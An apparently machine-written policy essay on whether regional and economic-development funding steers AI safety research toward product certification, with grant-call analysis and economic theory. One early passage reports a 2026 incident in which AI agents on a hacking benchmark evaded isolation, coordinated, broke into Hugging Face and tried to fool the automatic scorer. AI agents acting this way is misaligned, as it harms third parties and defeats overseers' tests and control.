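# AI safety research funded as regional industrial policy: effects on the research agenda

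## Economic-development money and AI safety research: background

Many research centres for "safe", "trusted" or "responsible" artificial intelligence depend on public money whose stated purpose is economic growth, jobs or competitiveness in a region or country. The main examples are in Germany, France, Belgium, the United States and Australia. The centres' work ranges from testing software that factories already use to studying ways that far more capable systems might deceive people or slip out of their control. A funder that wants jobs may have reason to prefer the first kind of work. Evidence on whether such funding moves researchers toward it is scattered across grant documents, publication records and studies of research funding in other fields.

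### Two kinds of work called AI safety

CEA-List, a French public research institute, built AIMOS, a program that tests AI models by altering their inputs. In one trial, engineers tested models that inspect rear-axle welds for the carmaker Renault. They made the photographs steadily blurrier and ranked the models by how stable their results stayed. France 2030, a national investment plan, funded the work, and CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* presents it as a matter of French economic competitiveness and "industrial sovereignty".

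In July 2026 the American company OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by setting tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, to work on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators relied for much of the reading on AI agents that they called often unreliable. OpenAI (2026) had at first reported that its models were looking for the test's solutions,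 but the METR investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until about a week later.

The term "AI safety" is used for both security incidents and industrial engineering. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, applied it to the July break-in in a comment in OpenAI's announcement. Five years earlier, Mattioli and Gelin (2021) presented an industrial roadmap at the SafeAI workshop, and their slides listed robustness tests, certification methods and code for embedded components as planned outputs.

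The weld case is an example of product assurance: testing, documenting and certifying that a specific AI application works as intended in its stated conditions of use. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain, and much of the work is writing them down. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, a scoring scheme for AI weld inspectors, requires a submitted model to handle photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees or shifted by up to 20 pixels, and blur up to the point where the weld disappears. Past that point, the model should flag the image instead of judging it. The penalty is 3,000 points for passing a bad weld and 30 for rejecting a good one. The final score is a weighted average: 30% for ordinary performance, 25% for robustness, 20% for detecting unusable images, 15% for accurate reporting of uncertainty, and 5% each for handling unfamiliar weld types and conditions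 that drift over time.

All of this assumes that someone can list the conditions and put a price on each error. That list is hard to write for advanced-AI risk research, which deals with dangers that grow with general capability, such as loss of control, deceptive behaviour and skill at hacking. A highly capable model might look for whatever is scoring it, which a weld-inspection model does not do. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023 were referring to this second field when they wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats that passage as the background to the AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study and test the risks of advanced models.

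The two fields also mean different things by risk. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic et al., 2023) includes a certification-style report for a factory inspection model. The entry under malfunctions that might affect customers is "no risk", because the model served only internal quality control. Basing risk on use in this way is sensible for a camera on a production line. But for a model that can hack, much of the risk comes from what it can do, including in uses that nobody planned.

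Some work belongs to both fields, which makes them hard to count separately. One example is robustness research, which aims to keep a model's judgement of a photograph the same when the image is blurred, and to keep a model refusing to help with an attack when the request is cleverly worded. Another is uncertainty estimation. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a defect detector that is trained partly on artificial images and reports how sure it is, so that people need to check only the ambiguous parts. The results are preliminary, but someone supervising thousands of software agents would also want to review only the uncertain cases.

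Interpretability, the study of why a model gives its output, also applies to both industry and AI safety. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), papers on factory inspection usually show a heatmap over "the right region" without checking whether the highlighted pixels drive the model's prediction. The paper sets out a numerical test for this. OpenAI has a similar problem. Forlini writes that after the July incident, the company began to monitor its agents' chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) much more closely. This monitoring helps only to the extent that the text reflects what drives the agents' actions.

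Classifying a paper requires checking which system it studies and which failure it is about, because the word "robustness" in its title is not enough. Even when a method is useful in both fields, a result in one may not carry over to the other. A detector that sorts images into "good" and "bad" is very different from an agent that can choose among thousands of actions.

### How economic-development funding works

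Economic-development funding here means any public money whose stated purpose is growth, jobs or competitiveness in a region or country, whichever ministry pays it. It is regional industrial policy when it targets the firms and workers of a particular place. The money may come from the EU, a national government or a regional government, and often comes from several of them at once.

The largest European instrument is the European Regional Development Fund (ERDF; EFRE in German), which the EU created in 1975 to narrow the economic gaps between its regions. The European Parliament's *European Regional Development Fund (ERDF)* puts its budget for 2021–2027 at around €226 billion. The maximum share of a project's cost that the fund covers depends on the region's output per head. It is 85% in the poorest regions, those below 75% of the EU average, 60% in the middle group and 50% in regions above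 the average. The rest is the matching money that recurs in grant conditions, and it must come from other sources, such as the regional government, a university or companies. A €10 million laboratory in a prosperous region, for example, can get at most €5 million from the ERDF.

In return, the fund expects economic results. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1058* (2021), the fund's support for innovation should follow a regional strategy of "smart specialisation". Firms, universities and public authorities together choose the fields in which their region has an advantage, and match its research strengths "with business needs". The regulation also names job creation in small and medium-sized firms as an aim. Regione Campania's *Regulation defining the specific objectives and scope* lists infrastructure and applied research, including industrial research, among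 the activities the ERDF can pay for. A fund that pays for infrastructure such as a building has much less control over the research done there than a fund that pays for a project with agreed results.

Former coal regions have further sources of funding. The ERDF's remit includes converting declining industrial regions, and the EU has added a Just Transition Fund for the places hit hardest by the move away from fossil fuels. A 2020 German law provides up to €40 billion until 2038 for the country's coal regions, including the Rhineland and Lusatia. A research institute brings salaried jobs to an area whatever its staff study, so it can serve the purpose of these funds without the funders dictating its research topics.

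Several of the best-documented programmes are national and should not stand in for regional ones. One is Confiance.ai, the French programme that paid for AIMOS. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) gives its aim as keeping French companies technologically ahead, and its founding members include Airbus, Renault, Thales and Safran. That is economic-development funding, but it does not have to create jobs in any particular district. EU-wide research funding is even further from regional policy. HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) describes six projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. They also work on explainability, robustness and uncertainty, and test their results in named sectors such as healthcare, finance and manufacturing. Horizon Europe is an imperfect comparison because competitiveness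 is among its aims too. Still, if funding without a regional purpose supports much the same work, the regional purpose may explain little of the research agenda.

Funders of applied research often state how finished they want the results to be, and for this they use the technology readiness level (TRL). NASA devised the scale, and the EU's version has nine steps:

| TRL | What the developers have shown |
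|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principle observed |
| 2 | Technology concept formulated |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept |
| 4 | Technology works in the laboratory |
| 5 | Technology works in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Technology demonstrated in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in operation |
| 8 | System complete and qualified |
| 9 | System proven in operation |

A tool tested on a carmaker's own photographs is at about technology readiness level 5 or 6, and regular use in the plant would take it to 9. Research on whether a future model might conceal its aims is mostly between levels 1 and 3. A funding call that requires level 6 would therefore exclude much of the research on advanced-AI risk, even without mentioning it. Some work would still be eligible, such as software that monitors agents for unwanted behaviour. This software already has users, and OpenAI's inadequate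 monitoring in July showed a practical need for better monitoring.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, creates demand for both kinds of work, whoever funds it. The Act treats some AI systems as high-risk because of how they are used, for example in hiring, education, credit or law enforcement, or as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and security. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, must document them. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The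 general-purpose rules have applied since 2 August 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. The high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards were not ready. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

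The same amendment weakened the legal case for certifying factory AI. The law firm Cooley explains that most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery, which now follows its own sector's rules, and that a function that merely assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure endangers nobody. A weld-inspection tool that advises quality staff would probably not count as high-risk. In 2024 IRT SystemX called Confiance.ai "vital in implementing the AI Act" in industry, an argument that is now harder to make for such tools. The Act, rather than the source of funding, may still explain any shift toward certification in the early 2020s, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and researchers could anticipate it whoever funded them.

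### The hypothesis

The testable hypothesis is that economic-development funding causes researchers to do more product assurance and less advanced-AI risk research than they would have done with money that carried no economic aim. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, if a coal region opens an institute and staffs it with engineers who would otherwise have worked on machine vision for a supplier, product assurance grows but advanced-AI risk research loses nobody. Economists call research "additional" if it exists only because a given funder paid for it. If the institute's research is additional, the money did not divert people from graver problems, though one can still object that it could have funded something better.

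Steering, in the strict sense, occurs when a funder's terms cause researchers to work on topics they would not otherwise have chosen. It should appear in the publication record as a change of topic. For example, a group that wrote about deception in language models before its grant would write about inspection systems during it, and might return to deception once the money ran out. A change of topic alone is weak evidence of steering, because research fashions and laws also change. The evidence is much stronger if groups with similar publication records that applied for the same money and were rejected kept working on their earlier topics.

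A funder may also pick researchers who already worked on the topics it wants. In that case, the winners' papers are similar before and after the award, and differ from the losers' papers in both periods. The field as a whole may still change even though no researcher has changed topics, since the winners can hire and train more people to do the same kind of work.

Relabelling means describing unchanged work in a funder's vocabulary to win its money. Proposals and project pages would fill with words like "certification" and "competitiveness", while the methods, datasets and cited literature stayed the same. Organisations can also relabel ordinary quality engineering as AI safety. Such relabelling would make AI safety research look more industrial even if no safety researcher had changed topic. Araujo and colleagues encountered a related problem with the Chinese AI Safety Network, a grouping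 of research organisations. They could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its website or whether its members would have done the work anyway.

A grant's effect on the research agenda is hardest to judge at new institutes, because they have no publications from before the grant. The useful evidence is each staff member's publications from earlier jobs and whether the post they applied for already specified the topic.

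## Why a regional funder might prefer product certification: the theory

A regional funder might steer research toward product certification because more of the benefit stays in its region. Officials who run a regional fund answer to voters, auditors and ministers for what happens there. Certification helps firms these officials can name, such as a local supplier whose inspection software sells better once a testing body has certified it. Reducing the risk from advanced AI helps people everywhere, so the region that pays for the research gets almost none of the benefit. If all of this holds, officials choosing between two equally good teams will choose the one that works on certification, even if they take the more distant dangers seriously.

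### A numerical example

Suppose a region of eight million people can pay for one of two projects, each costing €2 million. Project A would develop a certification method for factory cameras. Its total benefit would be €10 million, of which 40%, or €4 million, would go to people and firms in the region. Project B would study how to detect deception in highly capable models. It would be worth €100 million worldwide, but if that benefit were spread evenly over humanity, the region's share would be 0.1%, or €0.1 million. B's total benefit is ten times A's, but the region would get back twice its spending from A and only a twentieth of it from B. A ministry that counts only local benefits would therefore fund A unless B were worth more than €4 billion worldwide.

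Now suppose that B also brings €5 million of local salaries and investment, because a national ministry will build a laboratory if the region contributes, and that A brings nothing similar. B is then worth €5.1 million to the region against A's €4 million, so the regional ministry, with the same motive as before, funds B. Any local spending above €3.9 million would have been enough. The wish for local benefits therefore does not determine the research agenda by itself. Officials who must report jobs will count each post in full, although an economist would object that most of the people hired would have earned something elsewhere.

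A funder with a larger territory has a weaker preference for A. The EU, with about 450 million people, would get roughly €5.5 million of B's benefit, and all €10 million of A's if every user of the method were European. It would still prefer A, but by less than two to one, compared with forty to one for the region. *R&D is a huge externality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a large economy such as the United States keeps much of the value of its own research.

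The example also favours A by assuming that the certification method would not have been developed without the grant. If the local firms would have paid for it themselves, the €4 million is not a return on the region's grant.

### Research as a public good

Economists first made this kind of argument about companies. Nelson set it out in a 1959 paper, which he revisited in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006). In the later essay's abstract, he says the value of basic research lies in the inventions it makes possible, whose range is unpredictable but often large. A company that pays for such research can expect much of the benefit to go to others.

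Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why companies invest too little in research. Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the inventor's incentive to succeed. It produces information, which a buyer can copy for almost nothing. Information can also serve any number of users equally well, so any price that rewards the inventor keeps some users away. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose users are mostly other researchers. In his example, someone who discovers that a metal resists great heat might charge manufacturers who use the metal, but could hardly charge a chemist who reads about the discovery and starts testing related metals.

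Arrow also suggested, tentatively, that markets are biased against major inventions, because inventors can more easily keep the gains from small improvements than from large ones. Suppose a product costs €10 to make and competition keeps its price at €10. An inventor who cuts the cost to €9 can charge manufacturers €1 a unit. The price stays at €10, so the inventor keeps the whole gain. An inventor who cuts the cost to €2 could charge €8, but may earn more by charging €5, because the price then falls to €7 and sales rise. Buyers would then get part of the gain.

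Arrow proposed that government, or some other body not bound by profit-and-loss criteria, pay for research. He did not apply this argument to regions, but it extends to them easily. A regional government that judges projects by their local return is applying its own profit-and-loss test, and may reproduce the shortfall in research that public money was supposed to correct.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and its provider cannot exclude anyone. Scientists who met in Venice called AI safety as a whole a public good because AI's risks are global, in a statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers the implications. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, more narrowly expects the market to undersupply exploratory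 research, which has high upfront costs and whose results competitors can use. Much safety research makes small improvements to established techniques, such as training chatbots on human ratings, and companies do plenty of it. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and he argues for making such insurance compulsory, but his claim about exploratory research does not depend on that proposal.

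Trout also distinguishes accidents that harm a product's customers from accidents that harm third parties. Customers who can judge a product's safety will pay more for a safe one, which gives its maker a reason to take care. Hugging Face was not a customer in OpenAI's July test, so it could not make the test safer in this way. Customers' willingness to pay for safety weakens the case for regional funding of product certification, because public money adds least where firms already have good reason to pay. There is still a case for publicly funded certification, since buyers often cannot judge safety for themselves and a credible outside test helps them. But that case is weaker than the case for exploratory research, even though a regional ministry has more incentive to fund certification.

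Nelson came to think that explaining public research by market failure was incomplete, because it leaves out how universities and scientific communities work. He also gave up the idea that basic researchers take no interest in practical uses. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and trying to explain it led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. A weld-inspection model that fails in a way its engineers cannot explain might also lead to new theory. The share of certification research's benefits that stays in the region may therefore be lower than the 40% in the example, which would make the research less attractive to the region and more valuable to everyone else.

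### Smart specialisation

The theory behind European regional innovation policy also favours applications, for a different reason. In *Smart Specialisation*, Foray, David and Hall (2009) advised the EU's research commissioner on what a region should do if it does not lead the world in any technology. They thought that spreading money thinly over several frontier fields would achieve little in any of them. In their account, leading regions invent general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine or the microprocessor, which spread through the whole economy. Other regions usually do better to apply them to industries they already have, for example by using nanotechnology to check the quality of wine. In these applications, they compete with rivals of similar strength, and the specialists they train are less likely to leave because their skills fit the local industry.

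The 2009 paper does not discuss AI. It advises officials to consider, before supporting a field, whether the technology could renew a local industry and whether that industry is large enough to matter. Testing software for a car plant fits this advice well. In a region of car-parts suppliers, research on whether future models might deceive their developers would probably meet neither criterion, though it might meet both in a region with a large AI developer. Smart specialisation therefore gives no reason to expect the same bias in every region.

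Foray and colleagues wanted entrepreneurs, together with universities and laboratories, to discover what a region does best, and they rejected top-down industrial policy in which officials pick the topics. If a region follows that advice, researchers help set the agenda from the start. The EU Council adopted smart specialisation as the general framework for regional innovation strategies, according to EPFL's *EU regions*, but Foray, David and Hall (2011) wrote of a growing gap between policy practice and the theory, which they themselves called modest. A funding call's reference to smart specialisation is therefore weak evidence of who chose its topics.

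### Undone science

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or civil society groups want but funders neglect. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) developed the idea through four case studies. The paper argues that research tends to follow elite interests because it is expensive and elites set the agendas of public and private funders. It stresses that this is "only a tendency", because funders differ, elites disagree, and researchers can do some work without a grant.

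The closest parallel to AI certification is the regulation of chlorine. Regulators in the United States and Canada restricted chlorinated chemicals one at a time, whenever a detailed calculation showed that a particular substance was harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises both governments, wanted them to treat the whole class of thousands of substances as dangerous unless industry could show otherwise. A spokesman for the chlorine industry answered that each product needed its own assessment. The critics' deeper complaint was that testing substance by substance could never keep up with the number of chemicals, and that calls for more such tests helped sustain a system that could not work. Similarly, an AI programme could certify products for years without anyone in it asking whether developers can control highly capable general models at all. A field can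 produce a lot of safety research and still have a serious gap; according to *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine*, where research on a technology's risks is missing, there is often a much larger body of industry-funded work supporting the technology's safety.

The comparison is limited because chemical manufacturers had a direct interest in keeping the whole class of chemicals off the research agenda, whereas a carmaker that buys inspection software gains nothing from ignorance about deceptive models. If regional funders and their industrial partners neglect the subject, the more likely cause is indifference. Research also goes undone for reasons other than funding. One of the four studies drew on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities, several of whom had dropped topics for fear of activists or controversy. One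 would not work with primates because he did not want to attract animal-rights campaigners. An AI researcher might likewise avoid advanced-AI risk, whoever the funder is, because colleagues find it speculative.

### Four routes of influence

A funder's motive affects research only through what officials do, and they can begin by deciding who may apply. A call open only to engineering institutes in one region excludes most people who study advanced-AI risk before anyone reads a proposal. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) found evidence that a grant's design matters more for who seeks the money than for what the winners do with it. They offered American professors a hypothetical grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their research strategy, such as whether they would take more risks or work faster. Changing the grant by a realistic 15 to 30% moved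 the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. However, the hypothetical grant could pay for any project, so the study doesn't show what restricting the topic would do.

A funder also spends less by choosing applicants who already work on its topic than by getting other established scientists to switch to it, and economists have measured the cost of switching. But the applicants it chooses might have done the same work with other funding, if they could have found it.

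Scoring criteria affect everyone who wants the grant, including those who do not get it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a call awards 30 of its 100 points for use by local firms, and that reviewers give a certification project 25 of them and a project on deceptive models 5. The second project then needs 20 more points than the first on the other criteria to tie. *Governing Science* (Gläser and Laudel, 2016) reviews the few studies of how funders' priorities change the content of research. Most rely on interviews with researchers, and they point to a shift toward mainstream, low-risk and applied topics. Gläser and Velarde make the related argument that the more a funder ties money to specific content, the harder researchers may find it to keep up their own programmes.

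Applicants can write whatever earns the points. Gläser and Laudel found that such window dressing plays an important part in winning grants, but concluded that priorities still have an effect. How far relabelling can go probably depends on what the funder asks for. Any applicant can add the word "certification" to a proposal, but it is much harder to get a local firm to sign a promise to use the results of a study of models that do not exist yet. Relabelling can also have effects outside the grant. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that a field's boundaries influence whom the public regards as its experts, and more so once funding bodies build those boundaries into their own structure. If a certification centre is funded as AI safety, politicians may ask its staff for advice on dangers the staff have never studied.

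A rule that every project must include a company can shape research more strongly than points do, because the company supplies the data, the test site and often the problem. A team with access to a carmaker's weld photographs, for example, will write papers about welds. The partner may also have a say in whether the programme continues. Foray and colleagues warned that the interests benefiting from a programme might capture its evaluation. The effect depends largely on the company. Some partners contribute little beyond formally joining the project. But a bank that runs thousands of AI agents has an immediate use for research on monitoring them, and some of that research would carry over to more capable models.

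The last route is renewal. Arrow observed that contractors who hope for another contract have a reason to perform well, because the buyer will look at their record. If a centre's record consists of the firms it advised and the tools it delivered within three years, a director who wants the centre to survive will put staff on that work. A six-year study of deception that may find nothing is hard to defend at the midpoint. But researchers have freedom once the money arrives. Gläser and Laudel describe scientists who "bootleg" funds for new research under cover of an existing grant. A centre could similarly meet its industrial targets with half its staff and let the other half follow their own interests. If the funder counts only research posts, the centre need not hide the arrangement. Bootlegging is limited because it depends on slack in the budget and leaves the new topic without its own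 grant.

### What each theory predicts

The theories lead to different expectations about what funders ask for, what researchers produce and how regional centres compare with others.

| Theory | Grant calls | Research outputs | Comparison cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region wants local benefits from results | Reward local users and high technology readiness | Winners move toward product assurance; similar losers do not | Funders with larger territories support more advanced-AI risk research |
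| Region wants jobs and investment | Specify posts, buildings and outside money; leave topics open | Topics follow the people hired | Centres with similar staff do similar work, whoever pays |
| Smart specialisation | Name the region's strong industries | Applications in most regions; more general methods in leading ones | Regions with AI developers differ from regions with car plants |
| Undone science | Define safety as a property of single products | Many product tests; few studies of whether anyone can control general models | The gap narrows where funders are varied or outside groups have influence |
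| Relabelling | Any fashionable vocabulary | Proposals change; methods, datasets and cited literature do not | The same group describes the same work differently to different funders |

Funding calls that ask for industrial partners and finished tools fit nearly every theory in the table, so on their own they are weak evidence for any one of them. Research outputs distinguish the theories better, though evidence of selection would fit any of the first four.

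Comparison cases can test whether a funder that wants local benefits will prefer certification. Some Chinese city governments want growth but still support work on risks from advanced AI. A funder might do this if it valued having the institute more than its results. A regional centre that hired specialists in AI deception, kept them on that subject and still had its funding renewed would be stronger evidence against the local-benefit argument, especially if its funder had asked for industrial results.

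## What grant calls and funding agreements ask for

A call for proposals sets out who may apply, what applicants must promise and how reviewers will choose. The funding agreement then adds the targets that winners must meet. These documents are good evidence of researchers' incentives but poor evidence of whether research changed, because they would look the same if funders had picked groups already doing the work they wanted, or if researchers had relabelled existing projects. Groups that a call excluded may also have already had other funding.

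Of the four sets of terms below, two come from North Rhine-Westphalia, one from Wallonia and one from Oklahoma. All favour product assurance, but they leave researchers very different amounts of freedom. The aim of creating jobs seems to matter less than the demand for results that are nearly ready to use.

### An AI call for the Rhineland coal region

The Rhineland coal region (Rheinisches Revier) in western Germany plans to stop generating electricity from coal in 2030, and some of the federal money for its conversion goes to AI. *REVIER.GESTALTEN*, which the economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia issued in January 2025, sets the terms for this funding. The ministry offered €10 million in two rounds, in spring and autumn 2025, and capped each grant at €2 million.

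This was a general call for AI transfer, not a call for safety research. Transfer here means putting research results to practical use in companies, and the ministry wanted model applications that firms across the region could copy. Its six examples of suitable topics were automating processes, AI-based products and services, forecasting, robotics, new business models, and measures for explainability, transparency and data security. Only the last concerns trustworthy AI, and the ministry tied it to legal compliance. Applicants could propose other topics if the project would put AI into use.

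Companies and research institutes could both apply. A joint project needed either two companies or a company and a scientific partner, and the partners had to set the aims together and share the risks. A single applicant, such as a university, could also win funding by transferring a technology that nobody in the EU was yet exploiting commercially, or by developing an existing technology further.

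Before submitting anything, applicants had to consult the region's development agency and AI Village, a centre in Hürth that promotes AI locally. These advisers also helped them find partners. Advisers could easily steer projects at this stage by suggesting a more marketable version before any reviewer saw the original, and the list of winners would not show that this had happened.

Officials first judged a project's effect on the region, using four criteria from the federal law on coal regions:

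- jobs and training places, including whether a collective agreement covers them
- a more varied economy and a more attractive business location
- sustainability
- benefits for the area, especially the municipalities next to the mines

A project could be weak on one of these and still qualify. Applicants also answered seven questions about content, such as the company's expected gain and the technology readiness level. Rheinisches Revier gives no points for any of this, so reviewers could weigh the answers as they saw fit.

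For the last of the seven questions, applicants had to estimate how far negative effects might hold back the technology's transfer and its later spread through the market. The question covered harms only if they might slow this process. The ministry's examples include poor public acceptance, heavy use of energy or water, and incompatible systems.

Elsewhere, the ministry did consider harm in its own right. Applicants had to declare whether their project would significantly damage any of the listed United Nations sustainability goals, including biodiversity, full employment and gender equality. The list has no entry for AI systems that their operators cannot control, although an applicant could have raised this under "safe" cities.

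### Two proposals under the Rhineland criteria

Suppose two equally capable teams each ask for €1.5 million over three years. The first team, a car-parts supplier near Düren and a university, wants to build a tool that tests the cameras inspecting the supplier's welds. The second, a university group in Aachen with no company partner, wants to study when language models deceive their users, and plans to publish papers and free test software. The table rates both proposals against the ministry's criteria, leaving out the first content question, which only requires a clear description of the project. The ratings are judgements about invented proposals.

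| What the ministry looked for | Weld-testing tool | Study of deceptive models |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of research into companies | Yes, into the supplier's plant | No; other researchers use the results |
| Jobs and training places | A few lasting jobs at the supplier | Four or five research posts, mostly temporary |
| Varied economy, attractive location | Strengthens an existing industry | Might attract AI start-ups later |
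| Sustainability goals | Less scrap metal | A general contribution to innovation |
| Benefit to municipalities near the mines | Direct, if the plant is there | Little beyond the salaries |
| Gain for a company | Fewer faulty parts | None |
| Technology readiness level of at least 6 | Prototype runs on a real production line | Ends at about level 3 |
| The region's standing in AI | Modest gain | Possibly a large gain, from new specialists |
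| Range of other uses | Other kinds of visual inspection | Any organisation that uses language models |
| Sustainable operation of the business | Less waste | None |
| Negative effects that could slow uptake | Inspectors may distrust the tool | Hard to answer without a product |

The deception study does better on this list than one might expect. It would create about as many jobs as the weld tool, at least for three years. German universities generally pay researchers under a collective agreement, which would count in its favour. The ministry also considered the lasting presence of research institutions especially valuable to the region.

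The study fails the conditions about use: transfer, the company's gain and technology readiness. Failing on readiness alone would rule it out, however many people it employed. The ministry said it set the minimum at level 6 to fund only application-oriented solutions. The two proposals would differ little on the jobs criterion. This fits better with the theory that a region wants local benefits from research results than with the theory that it only wants jobs and investment.

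The ministry ran the call under the "knowledge and technology transfer" category of a federal funding scheme, and Germany has other programmes for basic research, so officials may have left out early-stage work because they thought it was another funder's job. If so, the call is little evidence of whether Germany as a whole neglects research on deceptive models. The omission would matter much more if an Aachen group could get only regional money.

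Now suppose the Aachen group changes its proposal. It finds an insurer in the region that uses AI agents to handle claims, and offers to build a monitor that flags when an agent misreports what it has done. The prototype would run on real claims in the third year. The project would then have a partner company, a commercial benefit and a readiness level of 6, so it could compete with the weld tool on nearly equal terms.

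After this change, the group would study the agents that the insurer already has and the failures that occur in claims handling. It would no longer study deception that appears only in more capable models, unless the researchers could fit that in around the insurer's work. If the researchers redesigned their project to win the grant, the ministry steered them, even though some of the new project is still advanced-AI risk research. The ministry did not steer them if they had planned the monitor all along and only looked for a partner. The proposal alone would not show which of these happened.

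### A competition that names the safety of AI systems

North Rhine-Westphalia also runs an innovation competition with money from the ERDF. Its third round, described in EFRE.NRW's *NEXT.IN.NRW*, opened in November 2024 with about €19.3 million of EU money for three fields together: the creative industries, AI, and information technology including cybersecurity. Under AI, the state listed five technical priorities:

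- AI that works with little data or other limited resources
- AI in uncertain and changing environments
- modular AI functions that users can transfer between settings
- foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many tasks) in production and administration
- "Sicherheit von KI-Systemen", where the German word covers both safety and security

Of the four sets of terms, this list comes closest to counting against the hypothesis. A funder with a regional economic purpose named the safety of AI systems as a topic in its own right, rather than as a way to obey the law. The competition pays for work not yet ready for the market, and its conditions and criteria set no minimum technology readiness level. A study of AI agents that mislead the staff of a public office could fit the priorities on both safety and foundation models.

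The scoring is less open than the list of topics. Reviewers award up to 100 points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Concept, quality and plausibility of the plan | 10 |
| Reasonable cost, value as a model, transferability | 10 |
| Equality, non-discrimination and sustainability | 20 |
| Contribution to the state's regional innovation strategy | 20 |
| Innovative and economic potential | 20 |
| Economic applications and competitiveness | 20 |

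The last three criteria, which cover regional strategy and economic value, are worth 60 points. An original idea with no market could still earn some of the 20 points for "innovative and economic potential". But the quality of the plan is worth only 10, and no criterion gives points for matching one of the technical priorities.

In an invented example, the weld tool earns 50 of those 60 points and the original Aachen study earns 25. Even with all 40 points on the other criteria, the study would total 65, so it would win only if the weld tool scored below 15 on them. A competent industrial proposal would score at least 15. The revised project with the insurer would come much closer.

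EFRE.NRW funds only joint projects of up to 36 months, and applicants must aim to turn the results into marketable products or services later. Industrial research projects must include at least one small or medium-sized firm from North Rhine-Westphalia. Each partner must account for between 10% and 70% of the cost.

Under these rules, a university could still carry out €700,000 of the work in a €1 million project, and the fund would pay up to 90% of the university's costs. If it worked with a local cybersecurity firm that wanted to sell monitoring software, it could spend much of that money studying how AI agents deceive. The competition can therefore fund research on advanced AI, but it favours research that a local firm can turn into a product.

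### Wallonia's 15% rule

Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking south of Belgium, funds work on trusted AI through a single agreement that runs from 2021 to 2027. *TRAIL*, by a participating laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles, describes the project, ARIAC (Applications and Research for Trusted Artificial Intelligence). The region provides €32 million to a consortium of five universities and four applied research centres. The project aims to create tools that use trusted AI and give Walloon industry a competitive advantage, chiefly in medicine, media, mobility and manufacturing.

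Like the German calls, the agreement has an economic aim, but it controls much less of the researchers' time. According to ULB, they must spend at least 15% of their time on the four sector themes and on contact with Walloon companies. Benoît Macq, the UCLouvain professor who leads the work, told Wallonia.be that the project could recruit 50 doctoral students. He wanted each to spend 15% of their time on challenges led by the applied research centres, in workshops for creating and testing solutions with companies.

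Fifteen per cent of a five-day week is three-quarters of a day. Across 50 students, that equals 7.5 full-time posts and leaves up to 42.5 posts' worth of time with less direction. The remaining time falls under five broad work packages: interaction between people and AI, trust mechanisms, the integration of AI with models, efficient implementation, and a shared "Factory" for testing tools. A student could plausibly study deception in language models under trust mechanisms and spend the 15% helping a broadcaster test a chatbot. The Aachen study had no chance in the Rhineland but might have fitted into ARIAC almost unchanged.

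However, the 15% is a minimum. Macq said that a third of the students, or about 17 people, do research in medicine. That is more than twice the 7.5 posts, so the sector themes seem to shape many whole theses. He also said that the institute does not do AI "for the sake of doing maths", and that practical questions from the field stimulate its research. Because Macq leads the project, a doctoral student who hears this may not feel free to spend the other 85% of the week on research about future models.

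The region may not have caused this emphasis. Some of the 17 may have joined laboratories that were already working on medicine. ULB also says that the consortium's members designed the project themselves and offered it to the region's AI programme. The universities may therefore have used the language of competitive advantage partly to present research they already wanted to do. The students' publications are better evidence of how they used their freedom.

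### Tulsa's plan for trustworthy drones

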